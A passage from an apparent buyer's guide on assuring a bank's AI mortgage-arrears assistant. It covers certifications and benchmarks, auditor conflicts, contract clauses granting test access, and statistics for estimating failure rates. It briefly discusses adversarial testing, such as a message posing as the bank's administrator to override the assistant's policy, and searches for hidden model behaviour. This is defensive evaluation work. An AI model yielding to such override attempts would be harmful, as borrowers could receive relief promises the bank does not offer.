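Certifiers need checking too. ISO (2025) published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for firms that audit AI management systems. In November 2025, BSI (2025), the British standards and certification company, announced that it was the first firm accredited by the UK's national accreditation service to certify organizations against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. The worry is reasonable, but it also helps BSI sell its own accredited service. The bank can ask which body accredited the certifier and confirm the answer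 with that body.

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the bank needs because it covers a particular AI agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC runs thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers the audit evidence. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for the same work, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. BSI also offers the audit through its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

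The AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with new tests every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells a customer-service agent and holds the certificate itself. That schedule suits a product that changes often. The tests cover several risks that matter to the arrears assistant, such as leaking customer data. But a good result against attackers does not show how often the agent fails with ordinary borrowers, and AIUC's scenarios do not include the bank's own list of permitted options. If a vendor offers this certificate, the bank should ask for the test results and check whether the tested agent was following a written policy like the bank's.

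AILuminate is a benchmark rather than a certificate. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sends a chat system 12,000 official prompts in each language, and specially tuned AI models score the replies. The prompts cover twelve hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and unqualified financial advice. Vendors cannot see these prompts, so they cannot easily train for them.

Every grade except the top one is relative to a reference system that combines two small models. A system earns "Good" if it breaks the benchmark's rules 0.5 to 1.5 times as often as the reference. Suppose the reference fails on 2% of 12,000 prompts, or 240. Systems with 125 and 355 failures would both be "Good", although the second failed almost three times as often. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a failure rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 failures on the same prompts.

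Each test is one prompt and one reply, so the benchmark cannot show whether a model gives in after a borrower pleads for eight messages. Its rule on financial advice is also looser than the bank's policy. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines unqualified advice as advice without a disclaimer. "You can skip May's payment, but please check with an adviser" might pass, even though it promises relief that the bank does not offer.

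MLCommons says its tests have only "negative predictive power", which means that a bad grade is a warning but a good one does not show that a model is safe. It also lists systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that have no grade because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. A missing grade could hide a poor score or reflect a company's general policy, and a buyer can at least ask the provider which is the case.

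Company ratings assess a company's practices rather than a specific model. MLCommons gave Mistral Large 24.11, with a filter on its output, a grade of "Very Good". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Mistral last among the companies it rated on safety. Both results can be right, since the first describes an older model with a filter and the second describes the company's practices in 2026. The bank would learn little about the arrears assistant from either.

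### Public schemes in Singapore and the UK

Singapore's program fits a buyer's needs better than most because it tests applications instead of foundation models. The AI Verify Foundation and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) started a pilot in February 2025, and by May they had paired 17 organizations that used AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They turned the pilot into a permanent sandbox that July. The foundation allows up to three months for the technical tests. In the mortgage example, either the vendor or the bank could apply if the project would teach the organizers something new.

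The testing firms run the tests and may charge for them. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the organizers were working toward partial funding for the application's builder or user, with testing in Singapore as one of the conditions. The results stay confidential between the tester and the organization that entered. Participants publish a case study without the results, and nobody issues a certificate. The bank must therefore ask the vendor for the results unless it enters the sandbox itself, in which case it gets them directly and can have its own policy tested.

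The foundation also planned to start accrediting the testing firms themselves in the third quarter of 2026, free of charge and for 12 months at a time. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns buyers, more directly than most assurance providers do, that an accredited firm's assessment will not cover later changes to a system or risks from connecting it to other software. Buyers remain responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

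The UK government is working on ways to vet the people and firms that test AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, identifies problems with quality, skills and access to information. The government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* points out that the last two would depend on technical standards that are still immature.

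The government has set up a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and will identify the information that assurance firms need, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. It has also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, according to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third-party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*. These plans may eventually help a bank choose a competent tester, but they do not yet give it a credential to look for.

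| Evidence | What examiners assess | Who assesses it | How long the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages AI | A certification firm | Three years, with yearly audits |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC and an audit firm | 12 months, with tests every three months |
| AILuminate | Single replies to hazardous prompts | MLCommons | No fixed term; the grade applies to one version |
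| Singapore sandbox | An application in use or close to launch | A specialist testing firm | No fixed term |
| Singapore accreditation | A testing firm's competence | AI Verify Foundation | 12 months |

### Who pays, and who can speak

An auditor that depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. Enron is the standard example from financial auditing. Before it collapsed, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting, and a harsh audit could have lost Andersen both fees. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Such a limit would be hard to apply to auditors of the largest AI developers, because there are so few of these developers. An auditor that worked only for them would need at least seven clients, all paying equally, to keep each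 below 15%.

AIUC has several roles that could conflict. It wrote the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. According to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), AIUC's staff also help companies close gaps before the audit, a process that takes four to eight weeks. This help is useful, and penetration testers routinely do the same, but it gives AIUC a stake in the client's success.

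Insurance might correct for this, since an insurer that covers a bad agent has to pay the claims. For that reason, Brundage and colleagues think it could be good for insurers to pay auditors. But Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC earns a commission on policies that a partner insurer writes. AIUC would then lose much less from a large claim than the insurer would, although an insurer that kept losing money would probably end the partnership. Mindgard sells AI security testing and may see AIUC as a rival, so the bank should ask AIUC who pays when a certified agent causes a loss.

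Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it could not have done the work without OpenAI's permission, staff and data. An evaluator that needs access to a vendor's next model may soften its criticism of the current one, even if nobody asks it to.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's researchers to explain how the company had assembled its data, and audits from AAL-2 upward would include staff interviews. An employee who fears for her job may leave out whatever would embarrass the company. Brundage and colleagues draw on aviation to argue that people who report safety problems need protection from retaliation, and they propose protected channels for whistleblowers at the highest levels of assurance. When a report relies on interviews,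 a buyer should ask who chose the interviewees, whether a manager was present, and whether the company had agreed in writing not to punish honest answers.

### Sharing an audit

Few banks could afford to commission even an AAL-1 audit for one product, and the developer would have little reason to admit them. If F is the price of an audit, n the number of buyers who share it, and c what each buyer spends on testing its own use, then

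cost per buyer = F / n + c

Suppose 200 banks use products built on the same foundation model, an audit of that model costs $600,000, and each bank spends $40,000 on its own tests. If the banks shared one audit, each would pay $3,000 for it, and together they would spend $8.6 million on the audit and tests. If each bank commissioned its own audit, the total would be $128 million, mostly to have auditors ask the same developer the same questions.

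Customers have reasons besides money to share an audit. There are too few specialists to audit each developer 200 times. A developer might also let one team read its training logs in a secure room, under a strict confidentiality agreement, but it would never give 200 customers the same access. Brundage and colleagues list payments from business customers in regulated sectors among the possible ways to fund audits. Such payments would also make the auditors less dependent on the developer.

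The main objection is that a shared audit does not cover any one buyer's use. The auditors would examine the developer's model, but the bank's borrowers would talk to a version that the vendor had fine-tuned, with the bank's policy in its prompt and access to the bank's records. A model that behaves well in the audit may behave badly after those changes. Relying on the same report is also dangerous, because if the auditors miss a fault, all 200 banks miss it.

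This is a good reason to limit what a shared audit covers, but banks could still share the work of checking claims about the developer or the underlying model. Examples include whether the developer trains on customers' data, whether its published test results are complete, and how thoroughly it has searched the model for hidden aims. The answers would be much the same for every bank, at least until the developer released a new version.

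A smaller group of buyers could share the next layer of testing. If 30 banks buy the same arrears assistant, they could pay one tester to write several thousand messages from imaginary borrowers and run them on the vendor's product, without showing the vendor the messages in advance. Each bank would then have to test only what is specific to it, mainly its policy, its customer records and the way its borrowers write.

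## Negotiating access, evidence and contract terms

The bank can send test messages to the assistant as soon as it has an account, but it needs the vendor's help to remove the arrears policy from the system prompt, rerun last year's version, or see every test run behind the 99.5%. The vendor has the most reason to help before the bank signs the contract, so the bank should work out what access it needs and get it in writing by then.

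### What to ask for short of the weights

| Request | What the bank could check with it | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| A stable test endpoint, meaning an address that always reaches the same configuration | Whether a result repeats, and whether a new version is better | The vendor, while the developer keeps the version running |
| Output probabilities | How close the model came to a bad promise that it did not make | The developer |
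| Control over the start of a reply | Whether the model corrects itself after a bad opening | The developer |
| Raw text completion | How the model continues a text outside the chat format | The developer |
| Reasoning records | Whether the model considered the policy, or noticed that it was in a test | The developer |
| A version without safety filters | How much of the good conduct comes from the model | Developer, host and vendor, each for its own filters |
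| The vendor's raw test results | Whether the vendor's own data support the 99.5% | The vendor |
| Incident history | Which failures other customers have already met | The vendor and the developer |
| An expert's supervised inspection on the vendor's premises | Whether the vendor's records match its account | The vendor, for its own records only |

For the arrears assistant, the unfiltered version is worth more than it may seem. If the model alone breaks the policy in a share m of conversations, and a filter catches a share c of those violations, the failure rate that borrowers experience is

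q = m × (1 − c)

One model might fail in 3% of conversations behind a filter that catches five violations in six, while another fails in 0.6% behind a filter that catches one in six. Tested with the filter on, both have a failure rate of 0.5%, so a buyer can't tell them apart. If the filter broke down for a month, the first assistant would make 300 bad promises in 10,000 conversations and the second would make 60.

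The raw results should cover every run of the vendor's test, including the messages, replies and scores. Suppose the model fails in 1% of conversations, twice the advertised rate, and the vendor tests 1,000 conversations per run. A single run has about a 7% chance of showing at least 99.5% compliance. Over six runs, the vendor has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one such result that it could advertise.

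Output probabilities can reveal failures too rare to turn up in a sample. The chance that a reply opens with a particular sentence is the product of the chances of its words, each given the words before it:

P(sentence) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

If the word probabilities for "You can skip May's payment" multiply to 0.0004, the bank would need about 7,500 replies to the same message for a 95% chance of seeing that sentence once. With access to the probabilities, it could calculate the 0.0004 from a handful of requests. It would usually also need to control the start of the reply, because APIs that return probabilities normally do so only for the words the model picked and a few runners-up. The result is a minimum for the chance that the model makes this promise, since it could make it in other words. These forms of access matter more in a search for hidden behavior than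 in an ordinary compliance test.

An inspection would suit records that the vendor won't send out. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, penetration testers and potential acquirers. In the mortgage example, an expert could sign a confidentiality agreement, spend two days reading the test logs and the fine-tuning examples, and take no copies. The bank and the vendor should agree beforehand on the expert's questions and on her right to report an answer to each. Otherwise the confidentiality agreement could prevent her from telling the bank anything useful.

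### What vendors offer and what their terms allow

Buyers can easily get model versions with a fixed name, but vendors eventually retire them. Zava (2026) describes a recent case in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. On September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated September 29, 2025 would retire on November 30. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which customers used to test models, to shut down the same day. A bank should therefore keep its test messages and scoring on its own computers.

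Vendors add and remove the other technical features over time. In 2025 OpenAI's API returned word probabilities for some models but not for its reasoning models, and Anthropic's API returned none. Anthropic had long let customers write the opening words of Claude's reply, but dropped the feature with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly gave customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, and a summary can leave out important details. The bank should check the documentation for the exact version and host it will use, and assume that any feature the contract doesn't cover may disappear.

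A vendor that runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines can provide all of these technical features without asking the developer. If two vendors' assistants perform about equally well, this is a good reason to prefer the one built on open weights.

Buyers may also need the vendor's permission to run some tests. In 2025 Anthropic's usage policy barred customers from deliberately bypassing its models' restrictions to obtain harmful output unless Anthropic had authorized it, and OpenAI's terms of use barred users from bypassing its safety measures. Some providers prohibit benchmarking altogether, which forced MLCommons to leave some systems ungraded. Most of the bank's test falls well outside the bans on bypassing restrictions, because a message from an imaginary borrower pleading for a payment holiday is ordinary use. A message that pretends to come from the bank's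 own administrator in order to override the policy is closer to a prohibited bypass.

The vendor can't settle this alone, because it is a customer of the developer and can't grant the bank a right it doesn't have. If the developer mistook the bank's test for an attack, it might suspend the vendor's account and cut off all the vendor's customers. Brundage and colleagues want developers and lawmakers to create safe harbors that would protect people who test models in good faith and follow accepted practice. Until those exist, the bank needs written permission that covers the developer and the host.

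### Model terms from public buyers and regulators

A bank doesn't have to draft from nothing, because governments have published terms for their own purchases and for financial firms.

| Terms | Status in December 2026 | Who has to use them |
|---|---|---|
| US budget office memo M-26-04 | In force until December 11, 2027, unless the office decides otherwise | US federal agencies that buy language models |
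| US General Services Administration (GSA) clause | In effect since October 19, 2026; formal rulemaking still to come | Sellers whose language models handle government data under GSA contracts |
| EU model clauses for buying AI | Voluntary | Nobody |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding since January 17, 2025 | Most EU financial firms |

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), or memo M-26-04, explains how US agencies should carry out an executive order against "woke AI". Its list of documents is useful to the bank, though its purpose has little to do with mortgages. Agencies must ask for the acceptable use policy, the model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for system prompts, the types of output that filters block, evaluation results with their methods, and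 any changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model. The bank needs that last item most, because its vendor fine-tuned another developer's model. Vought advises agencies to avoid demanding weights where practicable, so a bank that requests them asks for more than the US government normally does.

Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. The criticism is fair, since nearly everything on the list comes from the vendor. GSA's clause goes further by giving the government the right to run automated assessments of a model for truthfulness, safety and other factors, and to suspend its use at any time, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. According to Zava, the contractor must also make its best efforts to let the government test the same system that government users have, which is better than testing a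 separate demonstration copy. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

The EU clauses are the most detailed on testing and audits. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a working document without official standing. They require the supplier to test the system before delivery against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. The buyer receives signed and dated test reports. The definition of the system's intended purpose also covers the supplier's sales materials, so the supplier could not easily dismiss them as irrelevant. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* include a lighter set for systems that may not be high-risk,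 such as the arrears assistant.

IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes these clauses as fast becoming a source of best practice for private contracts. Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, objects that the 2025 update was minor and that the official commentary gives little help with applying the clauses. The annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. A bank could fill it in with the restated claim, including the 0.5% threshold and the sample of 2,000.

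DORA covers technology suppliers in general. When a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must include precise performance targets, rights of access and audit, notice of developments that could seriously affect the service, and a transition period on exit. A supplier could meet the performance requirement with an uptime figure alone, so an EU bank would have to add its own target for the model's conduct. An American bank outside DORA's reach can still cite it when a vendor calls audit rights unheard of, because any vendor with EU banks as customers has probably already accepted them.

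### Clauses for the arrears assistant

The drafts below are in plain words, and the bank's lawyers would have to turn them into formal terms. The first one gives permission to test:

*The bank, and any tester it appoints, may test the assistant before and during the contract, including with messages meant to make it break the policy. The vendor has obtained the developer's and the host's written permission for this. The bank may share the results with its supervisors and with other customers of the assistant. It may publish them after giving the vendor 30 days to point out factual errors.*

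A vendor may resist publication more than testing. The bank can give up the right to publish results if it has to, but it should keep the right to show them to supervisors and the vendor's other customers.

Fixed versions and notice of changes belong together, because notice is of little use if the bank can't try the new version. GSA's clause requires the vendor to make "reasonable efforts" to give the buyer access to both the old model and its successor for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, one person would need about 167 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, to review 2,000 conversations. The bank would need at least two reviewers to finish in time for the results to affect its decision.

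*The vendor will run the configuration listed in the schedule. It will give the bank 30 days' notice of any change, with access to the old and new versions side by side, and the bank may refuse the change. Urgent safety fixes may go in at once, with notice the same day. If the developer or the host forces a change, the vendor will pass on the news within two working days and provide the replacement as soon as it can.*

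The last sentence is weaker because the vendor doesn't control the developer. GSA accepted the same limit in its clause, which gives the contractor five business days to pass on the notice when an outside provider retires a model. The clause also gives contractors seven days from when they identify a material change that weakens a model's safeguards to report it. The bank's assistant would handle about 2,300 conversations in those seven days. The bank also needs its own way to notice changes that nobody reports.

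An incident-notice clause should cover only serious faults. If 30 banks use the assistant and each has the 50 bad promises a month that the vendor's figure implies, a duty to report every one would produce 1,500 reports a month, and nobody would read them. GSA's clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a material violation of its terms, and that deadline is also reasonable for serious faults in the assistant.

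*If the vendor learns of a repeated fault in the assistant, or of a single reply that seriously harmed a borrower, at any of its customers, it will tell the bank within 72 hours. It will describe what happened and which versions have the fault, without naming the customer.*

The bank can copy most of the audit rights in the EU model clauses. Under those clauses, the buyer may audit once a year and after any substantial modification, interview the supplier's staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays its own auditor. It also pays the supplier's reasonable costs, unless the audit finds that the supplier has failed in its duties.

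*Once a year, and after any major change, an expert chosen by the bank may visit the vendor, read its test records, fine-tuning examples and incident reports, and interview staff without a manager present. The bank pays the expert. It also pays the vendor's reasonable costs, unless the expert finds a breach of this contract.*

The warranty makes the restated claim a contractual promise, and public statements are a poor substitute for one. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate cases. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. OpenAI responded to the allegations by pointing to safeguards such as parental controls. Even if the states win, their consumer-protection claims may not help a bank that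 bought a product for its business. Software contracts also often provide that the written terms are the whole agreement, which can exclude any promises made in the sales document.

*In the listed configuration, the assistant promises relief that the policy does not offer in fewer than 0.5% of conversations. The bank may test this every quarter on a random sample of 2,000, scored by reviewers whom both sides accept. If 16 or more fail, the bank will draw a second sample. If 16 or more fail again, the vendor will refund the quarter's fees and the bank may end the contract.*

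The second sample protects the vendor from false alarms. With one sample a quarter, a model that fails in exactly 0.5% of conversations would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm over three years. With two samples, that chance falls below 3%. But the bank also misses more bad models. In a given quarter, one sample would catch a model that fails in 1% of conversations about 84% of the time, and two would catch it about 71% of the time. The duty to refer borrowers in distress needs a separate warranty, with its own sample.

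A refund will rarely cover the harm. Suppose the bank pays $1 per conversation, or $120,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, which is a common limit. At a failure rate of 1%, the assistant makes 50 more bad promises a month than the vendor claimed. If each does $2,000 of harm, the extra harm exceeds the cap in less than six weeks. The right to stop using the assistant quickly is therefore worth more to the bank than a larger refund.

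*The bank may stop using the assistant at any time, and pays only for conversations up to that day. The vendor will hand over all conversation and test logs and keep the last version available for testing for 90 days. It will then have the bank's data deleted, along with any weights fine-tuned on them, and confirm this in writing.*

The order in this clause matters because nobody can rerun the assistant to investigate a borrower's complaint after its fine-tuned weights are deleted. GSA also requires contractors to delete those weights at the end of a contract, which protects private data.

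### What a small buyer can get

Even the US government had to negotiate its AI contract terms. After industry objected to GSA's first draft in March 2026, the June version added a carve-out for trade secrets, a cap on liability for decommissioning costs, and a chance for contractors to fix a breach before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections in August. The final clause kept a liability cap, at 25% of the affected order. It also gave GSA more power than the June draft, which had allowed it to suspend a model only until the contractor dealt with performance problems.

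A small bank has much less to bargain with, mainly because special terms cost the vendor about the same whoever asks for them. Suppose providing an unfiltered test version costs $50,000 in engineers' and lawyers' time. A vendor might spend that to keep a customer that pays $3 million a year, but not one that pays $30,000. Each extra person with access to an unfiltered model or a confidential test also adds some risk of a leak, which a vendor will accept more readily for a large customer. The vendor may itself be small and have little influence over the model's developer.

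Small buyers can gain bargaining power by pooling their purchases. Thirty banks that each pay $30,000 a year together bring a vendor $900,000, enough to justify the $50,000. GSA is also a purchasing pool. *AI for GSA Contractors*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the agency as using government-wide purchasing power. Small banks could negotiate one standard contract through a trade association, with one test endpoint and one yearly inspection for all members. The detailed rules under DORA already let financial firms rely on audits that they organize jointly with a supplier's other customers.

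Banks in a pool compete with one another, so they would need antitrust advice before negotiating prices together, though sharing test methods is less sensitive. If the pool publishes its results, banks that paid nothing benefit as much as members do, and members may stop paying. A pool may also settle for terms that suit its least demanding member, but a bank that lets its assistant change payment dates needs stricter terms than one that uses it to draft letters.

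A small bank negotiating alone should first ask for what the vendor can most easily grant: written permission for ordinary testing, an email before each change, a monthly contract instead of a three-year one, and a written answer on how many times the vendor ran its test. If the vendor won't let the bank test at all, that is a good reason to buy elsewhere. Refusing to host an expert for two days is weaker evidence of a bad product, because even a vendor with an excellent assistant might turn down that request from a customer that pays $30,000 a year.

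## Measuring how often the model fails

Testing the restated claim requires a random sample of 2,000 conversations, and a good contract lets the bank run them. The result can still be misleading if the test conversations are unlike real ones, if many are nearly identical, or if whoever scores the replies makes mistakes.

### Drawing the conversations

The best source of test conversations is the bank's own records. Suppose borrowers who have missed payments already chat with staff on the bank's website. The bank can have a computer pick 2,000 of these conversations from last quarter at random, because people who pick by hand tend to choose ones that are interesting or easy to read. The bank then replaces names and account numbers with invented ones, cuts each conversation off just before a staff reply, and has the assistant write that reply.

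OpenAI has tried this method on its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, had a newer, unreleased model write the next reply, and later compared its rate of misbehavior with the rate after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehavior and three releases, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the later rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a pointless web search as if it were using a calculator. Williams and colleagues expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

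Most of the largest errors arose because the test setup differed from the live service, for instance in how tools behaved, and not because users had started asking different things. The bank should therefore test the assistant with the same tools it will have on the website and a realistic copy of the customer records. Even so, an error of a factor of two would make a true rate of 0.5% look like 0.25% or 1%, so the bank should repeat the measurement on new conversations during a pilot, while staff still approve every reply.

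Because the claim is about whole conversations rather than single replies, the bank should have the assistant write its own version of every staff reply in the sampled conversations, and count a conversation as a failure if any of these versions contains a bad promise. This still misses some failures, because the borrower in the transcript was responding to a trained member of staff. If the assistant had given her a vague first answer, she might have pressed harder and drawn out a bad promise.

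The bank also needs to record what it left out of the test. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments and business customers' conversations, and they warn that their estimates best describe the remaining traffic. If 8% of the bank's borrowers write in Spanish and the test excludes them, the result does not cover them.

Buyers with no old conversations to replay could use a public collection of chats to check a general claim, such as how often a model makes up facts, though it would not help much with mortgage arrears. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often OpenAI's models misbehave in real use. Their predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, too imprecise to distinguish a failure rate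 of 0.3% from one of 0.9%. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehavior linked to agents' work.

### Adding hard cases

A random sample contains few of the situations that worry the bank most, so the bank should also write test cases for them. A borrower might plead in eight consecutive messages, or insist that somebody at the branch has already agreed to a payment holiday.

The bank should report the results for ordinary and hard conversations separately. Suppose the assistant fails in 4 of 2,000 ordinary conversations (0.2%) and 24 of 300 hard ones (8%). The combined rate is 1.2%, which doesn't describe either group. It also depends on how many hard cases the bank wrote, and would have been higher with 600 hard cases instead of 300, even if the assistant failed at the same rate in each group.

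Hard prompts are also a poor guide to everyday use. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts made by replaying ordinary conversations with OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The hard prompts did so 54% of the time, which is little better than chance.

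Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a more general reason for keeping the two apart. A perfect score on one set of prompts puts no limit on the failure rate for a different set, unless there is reason to think the model responds to both sets in the same way. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Real attackers may write more like the test prompts than ordinary users do, but Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare.

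The bank can combine ordinary and difficult conversations if both come from its records and it knows how common each kind is. Bereaved borrowers account for 5% of the bank's conversations. The bank could deliberately draw 600 of theirs and 1,400 of everyone else's, to learn more about the bereaved, and then restore the true proportions:

overall rate = 0.05 × rate for bereaved borrowers + 0.95 × rate for everyone else

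It can't do this for invented cases, because nobody knows what share of real conversations they represent.

### When the test finds no failures

A clean result does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − q)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

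(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support "under 0.5%", the bank needs at least 598 conversations without a failure, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 is about 597.6.

| Claimed failure rate | Conversations needed, with no failures | Review time at five minutes each |
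|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| Under 0.5% | 598 | 50 hours |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

The smallest test that could support the 0.5% claim uses 598 conversations and allows no failures, which makes it strict. A model that fails in only 0.1% of conversations, a fifth of the rate the vendor claimed, still has a 45% chance of failing the test. The same model would usually pass the test for the restated claim, which allows four failures in 2,000 conversations.

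Many published safety tests have fewer than 598 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. Kaur calculates that a perfect score on it gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. A model that gave a harmful answer to one such request in 1,000 would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. Kaur still considers such tests informative about failures that happen around 1% of the time, but supporting a claim of "under one in 100,000" would take about 300,000 clean trials. Finding a behavior that appears only after a rare trigger requires a different kind of search.

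The claim about referring distressed borrowers needs its own sample, because a random 2,000 conversations would include only about eight of the month's 40 with distressed borrowers. Even if the assistant referred all eight correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 31%. If the bank gathered a full year's 480 conversations with distressed borrowers and the assistant handled all of them correctly, the bound would fall to 0.6%.

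### When it finds a few

Suppose the reviewers have read 1,600 of the 2,000 conversations when the bank's committee asks for a result, and they have found four failures. The observed rate is 4/1,600, or 0.25%, half of what the vendor promised. The upper bound is the rate at which four or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(1,600, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)^(1,600 − i) = 0.05, summing over i = 0 to 4

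Here C(1,600, i) is the number of ways to choose which i conversations fail. Any statistics package can solve this, usually under the name Clopper-Pearson, which gives an upper bound of about 0.57% and a matching lower bound of about 0.09%. Because 0.5% lies between the two, the result neither confirms nor refutes the vendor's claim of 99.5% compliance, even though the assistant complied in 99.75% of the conversations.

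The bank should tell the committee to wait. If the last 400 conversations contain no failures, the total will be four in 2,000, and the upper bound of 0.46% will support the claim.

The bank can finish a planned test, but it should not keep adding conversations until it gets the result it wants. Suppose it checks the running total five times between the 598th and 1,831st conversations, and stops as soon as the upper bound drops below 0.5%. A model that fails in exactly 0.5% of conversations would then pass about 12% of the time, not 5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same bound for software that detects AI-written text, notes that stopping based on the results requires a method designed for that.

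Comparing two versions takes far more conversations than checking one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.25% takes about 7,400 per model. Even if the bank runs both versions on the same 2,000 conversations, which removes some of the noise, it often won't be able to tell whether an upgrade helped, though it can still check whether the new version meets the claim.

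### What repeated runs are worth

A vendor might report 1,000 tests without a failure, which would give an upper bound of 0.3%. The bank should ask how many different conversations there were. If the vendor ran 100 scenarios ten times each, the runs of one scenario are not independent, because an assistant that handles a question well once will probably handle it well again. A standard correction is

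effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the total number of runs and m the number of runs per scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. With an assumed ρ of 0.5, the 1,000 runs are worth 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182 independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 1.6%. The vendor's result no longer supports "under 0.5%".

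Kaur warns that putting an effective number into the zero-failure formula gives only a first approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate. When ρ is 0.5, the chance of a failure falls from q on the first run of a scenario to q/2 after one clean run, q/3 after two, and so on. Over 100 scenarios with ten clean runs each, the bound is about 1.0%, which is lower than the first approximation's 1.6% but still twice the claimed rate.

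A correlation of 0.5 between repeated runs may be too low. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The usual error margins, which treat every run as independent, were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. The correlation may be lower for the bank's assistant, because the study used a setting with little randomness and conversations about arrears may vary more than computer programs do. The bank could estimate the correlation by running part of its own test two or three times. If the assistant rarely fails, however, there will be too few failures to measure the correlation well, and the bank should assume a high value.

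According to Kaur, Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a model from 2023, said that the model gave a harmful response on four of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The published figures give a failure rate per prompt, but users receive individual responses, and nobody can work out the rate per response from those figures. Kaur looked at nine such reports from developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. A bank should ask for both numbers, and for the number of runs per prompt.

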